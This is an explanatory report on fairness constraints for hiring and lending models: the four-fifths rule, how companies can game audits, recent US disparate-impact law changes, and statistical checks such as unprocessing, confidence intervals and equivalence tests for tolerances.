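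They also warn that people had downloaded these tools at least 600,000 times. That total overstates how widely the threshold spread, because Fairlearn accounts for about 392,000 of the downloads. The other open-source tools had about 284,000, and a download does not show that anyone used the 80% figure. The tools' documentation is better evidence for their argument, because it shows developers presenting a rule of thumb as the law.

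### From an alarm to a target

An investigator applies the four-fifths rule to decisions an employer has already made. When a developer builds the rule into training, the computer searches for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim argue that this change of use creates problems the original rule did not have.

When the four-fifths rule is used as a constraint, its minimum becomes the target. If the most accurate model has a selection-rate ratio of 0.6, the constrained model will usually end up at 0.8, because raising the ratio further would reduce accuracy. The disadvantaged group is still a fifth less likely to be selected, but people are less likely to question the gap because the model meets the threshold. The model may also not keep meeting it, since a model whose true ratio is exactly 0.8 will fall below 0.8 in about half of all future samples.

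Raghavan and Kim describe a common procedure among companies that sell hiring software. After training a model, the developers compare selection rates, remove the information that contributes to any significant difference, and retrain the model until it passes. Companies describe this as a good-faith effort to prevent discrimination. It can also be a way to prevent lawsuits, because a plaintiff may find it hard to get past the first step of a case against a model that passes the expected test.

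Psychologists have long checked hiring tests for adverse impact before using them, but they traditionally weigh the result against other evidence and then decide what to change. Automatic optimisation makes those changes with no explanation. For example, a developer might not want the model to rely heavily on where applicants went to school, but the optimiser will not avoid this unless instructed to.

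#### What the ratio misses

The ratio ignores how well the model chooses within each group, a flaw Hardt and colleagues also found in demographic parity. Suppose an employer wants people who will stay for two years, and 60 of 100 applicants in each group would. The model accepts 50 from each group. In group A it chooses well and all 50 stay, but in group B it chooses at random and only about 30 stay. The ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet the model turns away about 30 people in group B who would have stayed, compared with 10 in group A. The early departures may also give managers a worse opinion of group B.

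The ratio, like any parity requirement at a single cut-off, can also be irrelevant to how an employer uses the scores. If the employer interviews people in order of score until it fills the job, a good ratio at the cut-off doesn't protect a group with few members near the top.

#### How a company can game it

Whether a model passes depends on the people it is tested on. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. There may be no useful model that passes in two places. A company that tests a model before selling it therefore has to guess who will apply, which lets it choose a convenient guess.

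A model that accepts 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in the other has a ratio of acceptance rates of 0.6. If the company adds 17 well-qualified people from the second group to its test data and the model accepts them all, that group's rate rises to 47/117, or about 40%. This raises the ratio to just above 0.8 without any change to the model.

Companies can game a significance test in a different way, by collecting less data. With 100 people per group, the original gap is 2.9 standard errors, which is clearly significant. With 40 per group and the same rates, the gap is 1.8 standard errors, and the company passes.

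A company may also be able to choose who counts as an applicant. If software searches a jobs website and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so the company could compare the ten with everyone on the site, people in the same industry, or people with suitable qualifications, and report whichever comparison gives the best ratio.

A regulator cannot easily prevent this by supplying standard test data, because different models use different kinds of input. One uses recorded video interviews and another uses questionnaire answers, so the regulator would have to collect a new dataset for each.

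#### What Raghavan and Kim would add

They would keep tests of selection rates and require three further measurements before a company uses a model. These measurements use records of outcomes, which developers have but an investigator usually lacks because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

- Predictive validity is how well the model predicts the outcome overall, measured at the cut-off that the employer will use.
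- Differential validity is the difference in predictive validity between groups.
- Subgroup calibration compares the outcomes of people in different groups who received the same prediction.

All three would reveal the problem in the retention example. Only 80 of the 100 people accepted across both groups stay. The model accepts 83% of the people in group A who would stay and 50% of those in group B. Everyone it accepts from group A stays, but only 60% of those it accepts from group B do.

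Like equality of opportunity, these measurements depend on recorded outcomes that may be biased. Raghavan and Kim suggest comparing the best predictive models for different groups, because a large difference between them can be a sign of biased records. They accept that no technical method can fully detect the problem. They also want companies to document their data and disclose the choices they made in an audit.

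Their most important safeguard is that passing an audit should not protect a company from a later discrimination claim, since immunity would reward it for choosing flattering test data. A later claim would use the records of real applicants, which the company cannot select in advance.

### The case for a simple threshold

The ratio has some advantages over the more sophisticated measures. An investigator can calculate it from four numbers, without seeing the model or knowing how anyone performed in the job. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that leaving out job performance protects the ratio from biased performance records. They also note that several models can be about equally accurate but have very different disparities, so pressure to pass a test of selection rates can lead a company to a fairer model it would not otherwise have looked for.

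Watkins and Chen suggest that regulators now place more weight on significance tests because statistical knowledge and computing are no longer scarce. But large datasets make a limit on the size of a gap more useful. If an online employer has 500,000 applicants per group and accepts about half, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant. An agency that investigated every significant difference would spend its time on trivial ones, which a minimum ratio could screen out.

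A clear number also lets companies know in advance what they have to do. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) complain that governments demand fairness in general terms, without setting priorities, and then criticise companies for whichever kind of unfairness remains. One of their examples is a lender that offered worse terms to a fictional graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. A White House document presented this as discrimination. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the charge would hold if the lender offered Howard's terms to graduates of a mostly white university with similar career prospects. The document does not provide an answer, so lenders cannot tell in advance what they have to do.

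They want developers to make deliberate trade-offs between different kinds of fairness, and argue that a model built this way should count as fair enough when the law sets no priority among them. They do not propose 0.8 as the remedy, and a selection-rate ratio would not resolve their example because it ignores the reasons for a difference in rates.

These arguments justify using a simple threshold to decide where to look first, but not treating everything above it as acceptable. A ratio of 0.75 or 0.85 would work about as well. A developer could sensibly investigate if the ratio is below 0.8 or if a significant gap affects many people. That would catch the employer with 2,000 applicants per group. It is also close to what the Guidelines originally recommended, with exceptions that the formula later left out.

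### New York City's published ratios

New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias before they use them. When Raghavan and Kim wrote their article, it was the only American law requiring audits of hiring algorithms.

The city's rules, adopted in 2023, require employers to publish impact ratios. For a tool that selects people, the impact ratio is the same ratio used in the four-fifths rule. Audits cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, which guards against some of the fairness gerrymandering that separate comparisons allow. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

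For a tool that produces scores, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. This gives a comparable number for every tool, but it may not reflect whom the employer selects. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, while 15% of group A and 5% of group B are in the top tenth. The published ratio is 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.33.

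Raghavan and Kim recommend that audits not give employers immunity from discrimination claims, and under this law they don't. But the law sets no threshold, and Raghavan and Kim observe that when audit requirements lack detail, some people turn to the four-fifths rule. A ratio of 0.8 may therefore become an unofficial pass mark.

### The law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, whose stated aim was to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact from civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law on discrimination in federally funded programs, to remove disparate-impact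 liability.

The most direct attack on the Guidelines was *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9 by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. The office concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race.

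The opinion would make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that this particular practice caused the disparity, and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. No ratio, however low, could establish liability by itself, though statistics could still be part of the evidence that an employer meant to discriminate.

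The Office of Legal Counsel objects in particular to the validation studies required when a practice has an adverse impact. It counts 34 essential documentation requirements for one type of study, 25 for another and 19 for a third. It also argues that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the Guidelines bring race into nearly all hiring decisions. In this second argument, the Office gives too little weight to the four-fifths rule, which generally exempts employers with smaller disparities from validation.

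The opinion treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That would appear to cover retraining a hiring model until its ratio for Black applicants reaches 0.8.

In a related case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would be liable for disparate impact before it takes such action. A ratio below 0.8 is weak evidence of liability on its own, because it bears only on the first step of a disparate impact claim.

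An employer that ignores a low ratio also takes a risk. The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and employers can still be liable under Title VII. Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into the statute in 1991, without a numerical threshold, so private plaintiffs can still sue. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* noted that courts continue to cite the Guidelines.

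The change in enforcement still matters, because many applicants will never know that a model treated their group differently. EEOC Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal criticised the agency's new enforcement plan for this reason, pointing to the growing use of AI tools that may contain biases. In *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, the law firm Reed Smith expects some employers to be tempted to scale back their four-fifths calculations.

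OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations through an interim rule that took effect on July 31, 2026. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, and the effect on private employers is limited.

The EEOC plans to rescind its own version of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the EEOC had sent the proposal to the White House for review, but there was no sign of a published final rule by early December.

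Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the best-known official source of the 0.8 figure but would not change Title VII. Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so neither the four-fifths rule nor its repeal can determine what counts as discrimination.

European law does not provide a number to replace the four-fifths rule. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires protection against bias as well as accuracy and privacy, but Bambauer and Zarsky point out that it neither sets minimum levels for these aims nor ranks them. A developer who wants a numerical tolerance for a model used in Europe therefore has to choose and defend one, and the American figure has no special standing there.

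## How can one test whether a relaxed guarantee still means something?

A claim that a model meets a relaxed parity requirement usually rests on a single number. The following five checks, done in order, help show whether the requirement restricts the model.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Measure the true gap on held-out data | The model satisfies a surrogate, or suits its training sample, but treats new people unequally |
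| Compare with the baseline model and a constant predictor | The requirement changes nothing, or leaves a useless model |
| Report the uncertainty | The sample is too small to confirm the tolerance |
| Vary the tolerance | The fairness setting does not control the gap |
| Try other metrics and cut-offs | A large disparity remains where nobody measured it |

### Measure the true gap on new people

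The developer should calculate the gap from the model's final decisions about people it was not trained on, not from the surrogate used in training. Flexible models fit their training data too closely, so cut-offs that equalise acceptance rates on that data may not equalise them for other people.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested a Fairlearn tool that gives each group its own cut-off. It applied the tool to ordinary models in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending, and chose the cut-offs on training data. The demographic parity gap started above 0.2 in 14 combinations of model and dataset. The tool reduced the gap in nine of them. In the other five, it reduced the gap only after the cut-offs were chosen on held-out data or a minimum group size was set.

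A developer who tries many models also needs fresh data for the final measurement. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of five points, and the developer measures each on a new sample of 200 people per group. If about half of the applicants are accepted, there is an 87% chance that at least one model will appear to have a gap below one point. Reporting that model's result would make the project look successful.

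Some methods make random decisions for people near a cut-off. The Fairlearn tool does this, and its results differed between otherwise identical runs until the researcher fixed the random seed, so an auditor should average the results of several runs.

### Compare with the right baseline

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, found that 254 of 308 experiments compared the fair model with the original one. Only four publications used a constant predictor, which gives everyone the same answer. Most researchers could therefore detect an inactive constraint, but few checked whether the fair model was better than a constant predictor. That check takes almost no work, because the best constant predictor's error rate is the share of people with the rarer outcome.

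Comparing a mitigated model with the original often shows no improvement in fairness. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks. The methods improved fairness in 46% of the scenarios and worsened both fairness and performance in 25%. Fairlearn increased the fairness gap in three of the four cases where the gap started below 0.05. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a good reason to measure the original model's gap before trying to reduce it.

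Developers also need to tune the baseline as carefully as the fair model. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat specialised fairness methods on images.

### How unprocessing makes methods comparable

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) asked whether newer methods had improved on postprocessing, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. Postprocessing keeps a trained model's scores and sets a separate cut-off for each group. Cruz and Hardt measured violations of equalised odds as the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive or false positive rates.

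Two errors had made newer methods look better than they were. One was comparing methods at different levels of relaxation. Suppose a new method is 80% accurate with a gap of five points, while postprocessing is 78% accurate with no gap. The new method appears two points more accurate, but if postprocessing would be 81% accurate with the same five-point gap, the new method is worse. Researchers usually ran postprocessing with exact equality, partly because popular software had no relaxed version.

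The other error was to compare methods built on different base models. If the new method uses a stronger type of model than the old one, its higher accuracy may have nothing to do with how it handles fairness.

Unprocessing corrects for both errors:

1. Take each trained model, fair or not, and keep its scores.
2. On validation data, choose the cut-off for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring fairness. This produces an unconstrained version of every model.
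3. Select the most accurate of these versions.
4. Using that model's scores, choose new cut-offs that minimise errors while keeping the violation at or below r. Repeat for r = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, up to the violation the model has without a constraint.
5. On separate test data, compare the results with all the original models at the same level of violation.

Cruz and Hardt used four standard types of model, alone and in combination with five fairness methods, which gave 20 algorithms. They trained 50 versions of each algorithm, with different settings, in each of 11 scenarios, for a total of 11,000 models. Five of the six datasets came from a US census survey and had between 0.6 million and 2.3 million records each. The tasks for these datasets included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage, and the researchers ran each task with four racial groups and again with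 the two largest. The sixth dataset was a medical survey of about 49,000 people.

In every scenario, postprocessing the most accurate model matched or beat all the others at every level of violation, within the margin of error. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Such methods can therefore be useful, but in these cases they helped by producing better scores, and separate cut-offs could then achieve any desired level of fairness.

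The study also found that relaxation can remove the need for random decisions. Exact equalised odds can require such decisions for some people, because the groups' error rates may not match at any ordinary pair of cut-offs. In one example, allowing a violation of 0.05 was enough to avoid them.

Some benchmarks turned out to be too easy. With two racial groups, the unconstrained models for predicting employment and changes of address already had fairness violations below 0.01, so any method could report near-perfect fairness on those tasks without doing anything.

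These results apply to tabular data and equalised odds. Postprocessing also needs each person's group at the time of the decision, which a lender may not be allowed to use. Unprocessing changes only the cut-offs, so it cannot restore information that a fairness method has removed from the scores.

### How many people does a tolerance need?

A measured gap comes from a sample, and another sample would give a different value. For large groups, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap is

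measured gap ± 1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

where p is a group's acceptance rate and n is its size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove the large-sample result behind this kind of interval.

With 200 people per group and acceptance rates near 50%, the square root is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, so the margin is 9.8 percentage points. Even a measured gap of exactly zero is then compatible with a true gap of nine points. To find the group size needed for a margin h, rearrange the formula:

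n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96/h)²

For a one-point margin, this gives about 19,200 people per group. The last column of the table shows how small the measured gap must be for the whole interval to fit within a five-point tolerance.

| People per group | Margin (points) | Largest measured gap that confirms a five-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 | None |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
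| 19,200 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The smaller group largely determines the margin. With 200 people in one group and 10,000 in the other, the margin is still 7.0 points. Equality of opportunity needs more data, because only people in the positive class count. If each group has 200 people, 80 of whom would repay, the margin rises to 15.5 points.

Comparing many groups can also make a disparity appear by chance. Suppose six groups of 100 people all have a true acceptance rate of 50%. The gap between the highest and lowest measured rates will still average about 13 points. A developer who reports only this gap will find a disparity that does not exist, and may try to correct it.

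Very small groups may be impossible to assess. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a model rejects half the population, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten before the difference is statistically significant. When it rejects 90% of the population, even a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. For small groups they recommend a Bayesian method, which gives more reliable intervals but cannot make up for the lack of evidence.

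Companies can weaken an audit by restricting access to data. In experiments in *Access Denied* (2025), cutting the audit sample by 70% reduced the share of results that fell within the original 95% interval from 100% to 68%.

### What does a pass mean?

Statistical tests of fairness can be designed to answer three different questions. The table shows the answers for acceptance rates near 50%, a five-point tolerance and the usual 5% error rate.

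| People per group | Measured gap (points) | Is there evidence of any gap? | Is there evidence that it exceeds 5 points? | Is there evidence that it is below 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | No | No | No |
| 20,000 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 4.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 20,000 | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |

The model in the first row passes any test for evidence of a violation because the sample is small. Its true gap could be well above five points. Only answering the last question can produce evidence that a model complies.

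Ferrara and colleagues and *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) address the first question, and the latter leaves the tolerance for a later assessment. Tang, Xie and Zhu address the second in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). Their method, empirical likelihood, weights the people in the sample as evenly as possible while making the gap equal a proposed value. The more uneven the weights have to be, the less plausible the value. The test reports a violation only if every value within the tolerance is implausible. In large samples, it wrongly flags at most 5% of compliant models.

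Tang and colleagues recommend this strict test for formal findings and offer more sensitive tests for early warnings. With their simulation settings, the most sensitive test raises an alert for about 12.6% of groups whose gap is exactly at the tolerance. It also raises an alert for about 5% of groups well within the tolerance. These alerts contain no information about the gap because they come from a part of the formula that compares two random halves of the same group. Tang and colleagues therefore treat an alert as a reason to collect more data, not as a finding of unfairness.

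*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) extends the second question to gaps in either direction. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) considers an auditor who collects a model's outputs gradually and can make only so many queries.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, ask the third question. They borrow equivalence testing from drug regulation, where a company has to show that a generic drug works like the original. The test assumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance until the data show otherwise. It has three possible verdicts:

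- Pass: the whole confidence interval is within the tolerance.
- Fail: the whole interval is outside it.
- Insufficient Information: the interval includes values on both sides of the limit.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to collect more data, since a small sample no longer helps them pass. Huang and Hooker also require the auditor to fix the tolerance and the method before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company that measures a gap of six points could decide that seven is acceptable.

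A model close to the limit is very hard to certify. For acceptance rates near 50%, Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula shows that an 80% chance of passing a five-point test requires about 3,400 people per group if the true gap is two points, 7,700 if it is three, and 31,000 if it is four. If the true gap is exactly five points, no sample is large enough. A developer who wants to prove compliance with a five-point tolerance should therefore train the model to a tighter one, such as three points.

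#### A company's audit of its own system

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) applies these ideas to Anterior's software, which helps American health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. The software recommends either approval or further review by a person. The researchers compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a tolerance of five points for differences in error rates.

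The results for sex, age and socioeconomic status were within the tolerance. Race was recorded in only 920 cases. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the confidence interval for the difference, −4.8 to 3.7 points, was just within the tolerance. After adjustments for differences between cases, the intervals extended beyond it. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly called the result for race inconclusive, which a simple pass-or-fail test might not have shown.

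Their five-point tolerance is generous, however. When the typical error rate is about 6%, it would allow one group to have nearly twice the error rate of another. The measure also combines two kinds of mistake. If the software wrongly approved 6% of one group's requests and needlessly delayed 6% of the other's, the error rates would be equal, but only the second group would have to wait.

### A joint test of fairness and usefulness

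*Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests two requirements together. The gap between groups in the share of people scoring above a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, must be at most ε. The average utility of the decisions, such as profit per applicant, must be at least r, which is meant to rule out policies that are fair but useless. The null hypothesis is that the population meets both requirements.

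The test works in four steps:

1. Take a sample of N people and treat the decision rule as fixed.
2. Find the smallest change in their characteristics that would give a population meeting both requirements. The size of the change is a squared Wasserstein distance, here applied to characteristics such as income instead of scores.
3. Multiply this squared distance by N to get the test statistic.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the statistic is above a threshold that compliant populations would exceed at most 5% of the time in large samples.

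The changes to the applicants are hypothetical. The distance measures how far the sample is from one that would comply, and it is zero if the sample already complies.

A pass means that the data do not clearly contradict the two requirements, which is weak evidence of compliance, especially in a small sample. Chen and colleagues describe their test as conservative because the threshold comes from an upper bound. This makes the test less likely to flag compliant models wrongly, but it also makes violations harder to detect.

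A rejection can also mislead, because it does not show which requirement failed. In the paper's simulation of sales to older and younger buyers, no customer can provide a utility above 2.0, so no population could meet two of the five minimum values tested, 2.4 and 2.8, however equally the two age groups were treated.

As written, the formulas for the gap calculate both groups' rates over the characteristics of the whole population, as if the same people belonged first to one group and then to the other. A lender that ignores group membership would therefore have a gap of zero, even if it accepted 50% of one group and 30% of the other because their incomes differ. The test can miss much of the disparity that demographic parity is meant to limit.

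*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) develops a related test for models that predict numbers.

### Vary the tolerance

A developer can train the model with several tolerances and measure the true gap each time. Suppose the baseline gap is 20 points. Tolerances above 20 should change nothing, and lower ones should reduce the gap. If the gap stays near 20 even when the tolerance is 10, 5 or 0, the tolerance does not control the gap, as happened with flexible models trained on the linear surrogate. The developer should also plot accuracy, with the constant predictor's accuracy as a reference line.

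This check can work even when the samples are too small to confirm that a model meets a tolerance, because the developer measures every model on the same people. Suppose a bank has 200 test applicants in each group. The baseline model accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B. An adjusted model changes one decision in ten and accepts 40% of each group. The measured gap is now zero, but its margin of error is 9.6 points, so the bank cannot claim to be within five points of parity.

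The bank can be much surer that the gap has shrunk. Nine out of ten decisions are the same under both models, so chance affects the comparison only through the remaining tenth. The margin for the change in the gap is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.059

The adjustment therefore reduced the gap by 20 points, give or take about 6. The bank could truthfully report a large improvement while admitting that it does not know exactly how much disparity remains.

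### Try other metrics and cut-offs

A model can have parity at one cut-off and large gaps at others. The developer should therefore measure acceptance rates at every cut-off the institution might use, including for combinations of groups that have enough people. Which model appears fairer can also depend on the summary measure used.

In experiments by Generali Lince and colleagues on the Adult dataset, the neural-network method FRAPPÉ reduced the Wasserstein distance to 10% of the baseline's, and the grid-based FairReg reduced it to 23%. But FairReg did better on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference at any cut-off between the shares of two groups scoring above it. FairReg reduced that distance to 17% of the baseline's, compared with 25% for FRAPPÉ. A lender that uses the scores to set interest rates might prefer FRAPPÉ, while one that uses them to accept or reject people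 might prefer FairReg.

Some measures also depend on how the developer groups the scores. To estimate total variation distance, researchers usually divide the range of scores into bins and compare the share of each group that falls in each bin. Generali Lince and colleagues repeated their measurements with 20, 50 and 100 bins of equal width, and with 50 bins holding equal numbers of people. Finer bins gave larger distances, especially for total variation, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

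Chance explains part of the increase. Suppose two groups of 200 people have identical score distributions, spread evenly over the range, so the true distance is zero. The measured total variation distance will still average about 0.17 with 20 bins, 0.28 with 50, and 0.39 with 100. Narrower bins contain fewer people, so random differences become relatively larger, and the formula adds them all up. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is less sensitive because it adds up people across bins before comparing the groups. In this example, it would average at most about 0.09 with any number of bins.

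A model could therefore meet a total variation tolerance of 0.3 with 20 bins and fail it with 100. Because the rankings are stable, researchers can still use total variation to compare methods on the same data with the same bins. If a model has to meet a set limit, the developer should fix the bins in advance and report the distance that chance alone would produce.

The choice between differences and ratios also affects rankings. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes a third option, measuring bias by how many people a test would need to detect it. The fewer people needed, the larger the bias. A standard test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap between error rates of 1% and 3% with about 770 people per group. It needs about 2,450 per group for 48% and 52%, and about 380 for 40% and 50%. The first pair has the largest ratio, but the last pair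 is the easiest to detect. This measure is useful for planning an audit because it shows how easily a disparity can be detected, but it may not match how much harm the disparity does.

The checks also need repeating after release, because the applicants or the model may change. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* proposes keeping a running total of how far each new gap exceeds 0.11 and raising an alert when the total passes 0.1. If the gap stays at 0.15, each measurement adds 0.04 and the third triggers the alert. The paper reports tests of this method only on simulated changes.

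### What no statistical check can settle

Every check above depends on the developer having chosen the right quantity to equalise. Selvaraj and colleagues rejected equal approval rates because medical guidelines properly differ by age and sex. They compared error rates instead, counting any disagreement with a nurse as an error. If the nurses were too strict with one group, software that copied them perfectly would have no errors and would pass. The researchers acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may be biased, but a larger sample of the same decisions would not reveal any such bias.

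*How to be fair?* (2024) raises the same concern about methods that optimise a fairness measure directly. These methods score well on that measure by design, but it is unclear how far this makes the model fair.

Huang and Hooker's main example shows how much depends on this choice. They analysed quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for the same driver in 923 postal areas. Average premiums were $482 a year in areas where most residents were not white and $356 in the others. After adjusting for the average cost of claims and for whether an area was in Chicago, they found that every insurer still charged more in the mostly non-white areas, by between $34 and $158 a year, and all 34 failed the test.

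The insurance industry objected that the adjustment did not reflect each company's own estimate of risk. A resident might object that the adjustment went too far, since a driver with a clean record pays the higher premium whatever the reason for it. More quotes would make the estimate of the adjusted gap more precise, but they could not show which adjustments are fair to the people paying the premiums.
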